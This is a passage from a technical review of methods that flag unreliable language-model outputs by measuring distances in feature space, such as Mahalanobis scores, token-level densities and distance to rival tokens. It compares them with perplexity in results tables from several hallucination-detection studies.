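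The method averages the feature vectors of the input tokens into one vector and those of the output tokens into another. It fits a Gaussian to each kind of vector, using 10,000 training examples, and computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new example's vector to the matching Gaussian. The relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, which represents general web text. For outputs, the method fits this second Gaussian to vectors from the model's summaries of web pages, so it reflects the faults that appear when the model works outside its domain.

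The usual alternative is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it generated. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. The table gives AUROCs for using the output distances to distinguish each source from BBC articles.

| Source | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
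| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was often lower on the CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC articles the model had trained on. In English–French translation, the input distance worked better than the output distance. Its relative version scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of nine test sets, while perplexity never exceeded 0.66. The relative distance scored 0.389, worse than chance, on the ninth set, which consisted of legal texts. These texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated them well, so failing to flag them did little harm.

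Ren and colleagues also studied selective generation, in which the system withholds text that it expects to be poor. People rated 400 summaries of texts from four sources on a five-point scale. The researchers measured the rank correlation of perplexity and output distance with these ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. For BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for distance. For all four sources, it was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for distance. Distance seems to have helped mainly by identifying sources that the model summarized badly, since it was almost useless for ranking summaries of BBC articles.

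Ren and colleagues combined the two signals by adding their percentile ranks, so a summary with higher perplexity than 40% of the others and a greater distance than 90% would score 130. This raised the correlation to 0.415. For translation, where they measured quality automatically, combining perplexity with input distance raised the correlation from 0.286 to 0.361.

### Token-level density scores

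General-purpose language models have no single fine-tuning task to define what is familiar. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging the features over a whole answer and then computing a distance was usually no better than rejecting answers at random. They instead compute a distance for each token and average the distances. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the score at layer $\ell$ is

$$U_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_\ell^2(h_{\ell,t})$$

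where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the feature vector of token $t$ and $D_\ell^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, or its relative version. The reference set consists of tokens from the model's own answers to training questions, but only from answers that passed a correctness check. Using all the answers gave worse results. Layers near the middle of the network usually worked best.

These scores need labelled answers for the reference set but no further training. A supervised step removes the need to choose a layer. It uses half the labelled answers to fit the reference distributions and the other half to train a linear regression, which predicts an answer's quality from its scores at all layers. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the method compresses the scores to ten numbers before the regression. The regression can also use the sequence probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities.

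The table gives prediction–rejection ratios for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A ratio of 0 means the score is no better than random rejection, and 1 means it rejects the worst answers first. The distances are relative Mahalanobis distances. The regression in the last column was trained only on other datasets.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Distances | Distances and probability | Both, trained on other datasets |
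|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | – |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | – |

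Distances alone did better than sequence probability on three of these datasets and worse on the other three, with a large gap on TriviaQA. The combination did better than probability on five of the six, but it did worse on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA when the regression had not been trained on the dataset being tested. A different way of combining the signals did better, with ratios of 0.355, 0.283, 0.644 and 0.770 on the first four datasets. It added about 5% to 8% to the running time, whereas methods that compare several sampled answers added at least 315%.

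Because the reference set contains only the model's past correct answers, a large distance means that the text is unlike those answers, not that it is unlike the pretraining data. Two other methods also measure the distance to wrong answers. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) prompts a model to generate true and false examples, which reduces the need for human labels. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) combines the two distances for each token with the model's confidence. Comparing the two distances addresses the objection by Li, Lu and colleagues that a model of familiar data supplies only one of the two terms in the ratio needed for detection. However, the false examples must resemble the errors that occur in use.

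Without such refinements, distance scores do poorly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four kinds of task and three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each ranked among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer can look typical because the same model writes both true and false answers.

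### Distance to rival tokens

Many of these researchers use "hallucination" broadly, to mean a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) look for hallucinations without reference answers. They treat each token as a class and ask how far the feature vector would have to move for another token to have the highest logit.

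Let $\hat c$ be the token with the highest logit, $c$ a rival, and $w$ and $b$ the last layer's weights and constants. The distance from the feature vector $z$ to the boundary where the two tokens tie is

$$\tilde D(z, c) = \frac{\bigl\lvert (w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat c} - b_c) \bigr\rvert}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. If the gap is 3 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 1.5, the distance is 2. This is a lower bound on how far $z$ must move for $c$ to have the highest logit, because $c$'s logit must also exceed those of all the other tokens. The bound is exact for the token with the smallest distance.

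The method divides each distance by the distance from $z$ to the mean of the training features, averages over the $k$ strongest competing tokens, and then averages over the tokens in the answer. A low score suggests a hallucination. Limiting the first average to $k$ tokens excludes irrelevant ones but made little difference. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.686 with one competing token, 0.692 with 1,000 and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary.

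The mean of the training features is also unavailable, so the researchers replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. If the last layer has no constants $b$, as in the Llama model they tested, this point is the origin. Doubling the length of $z$ then doubles both the distance to the boundary and the divisor, so the score doesn't change. The score therefore measures how clearly one token leads the others. Like softmax confidence, it depends on distance to a boundary, so a feature vector far from anything seen in training can still score high.

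The table compares AUROCs on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CSQA) and on two sets of mathematical problems. The middle column shows the highest AUROC among the existing methods tested on each model.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Best existing method | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.764 |
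| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.782 |
| Qwen-3-32B, CSQA | 0.584 | 0.594 | 0.657 |
| Qwen-3-32B, GSM8K | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Qwen-3-32B, AQuA | 0.539 | 0.582 | 0.654 |

Boundary distance did best every time, usually by 2 to 7 percentage points, and increased the time per token by only about 2%. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.678, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. The AQuA results are less certain because the test had only 254 questions, and boundary distance had only three competing methods on the largest model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

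### Familiar subjects, false answers

Using distance to detect false answers assumes that a model is less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this assumption by giving two models 12,293 factual statements to complete. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each subject appeared in pretraining. Llama-3-8B was right 5% of the time for the least popular subjects and 52% of the time for the most popular. The model was more reliable on familiar subjects, but almost half its answers about the most popular ones were still false.

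Some of these false answers came from strong associations. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may say that he was born there. To find such cases, the researchers blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the answer. If blocking it changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as associated.

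A classifier trained on the features of the last token separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the other errors. For the probability of the answer, the AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.86. Neither is a distance score, but if a classifier trained on both kinds of answer separates them poorly, a simple distance in the same features probably will too. In the visualizations by Cheang and colleagues, the features of associated errors largely overlapped with those of correct answers.

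A model can also be right about an input unlike its training data, such as a sum of two numbers that never appeared together there. A distance score may not be high for such a problem, even though it is new. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) found that the output features of different kinds of mathematical problem overlap heavily, and proposed tracking how the features change from layer to layer instead.

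Outside researchers generally cannot see the features of commercial models, so the evidence on those models is indirect. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all since superseded, on 2,925 questions. Each question described a scientist and offered two names, and a single fact ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Depending on the model and its settings, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had correctly answered separate questions about both candidates. Because the models could supply the relevant facts in these cases, a measure of how familiar the facts were would not have caught the errors.

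Hu and colleagues also tried to detect such errors in Llama-3.1-8B. Three detectors that used the model's internal features had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. A checker that compared the answer with full profiles of both scientists reached 0.987, but it had information that the other detectors lacked.

### Moving to other topics

A detector fitted to one topic may not work on another. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on the activity of individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Across six topics, including law, finance and science, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the training topic and 0.563 on a different one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), simple classifiers of features from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 transferred well among five kinds of true and false statement but failed to detect sycophantic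 lies. Classifiers trained on all the kinds together worked well on all of them. Neither study measured distances, but a distance score whose reference set contains correct answers from only one topic could have the same weakness.

The threshold can also fail to transfer between topics. In *HalluScan*, 93% of answers to scientific questions were false, compared with 2.5% for commonsense questions. Thresholds tuned on topics with many false answers flagged far too many answers to the commonsense questions, where the F1 score was only 0.06.

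Even on the same kind of task, internal features may add little to a detector that already uses the model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) first combined the available output signals into one strong detector, then added the model's hidden states. Adding them raised the AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions and 0.004 on open-ended ones. A distance score that beats perplexity alone might therefore have a much smaller advantage over a well-built detector that uses only the output.
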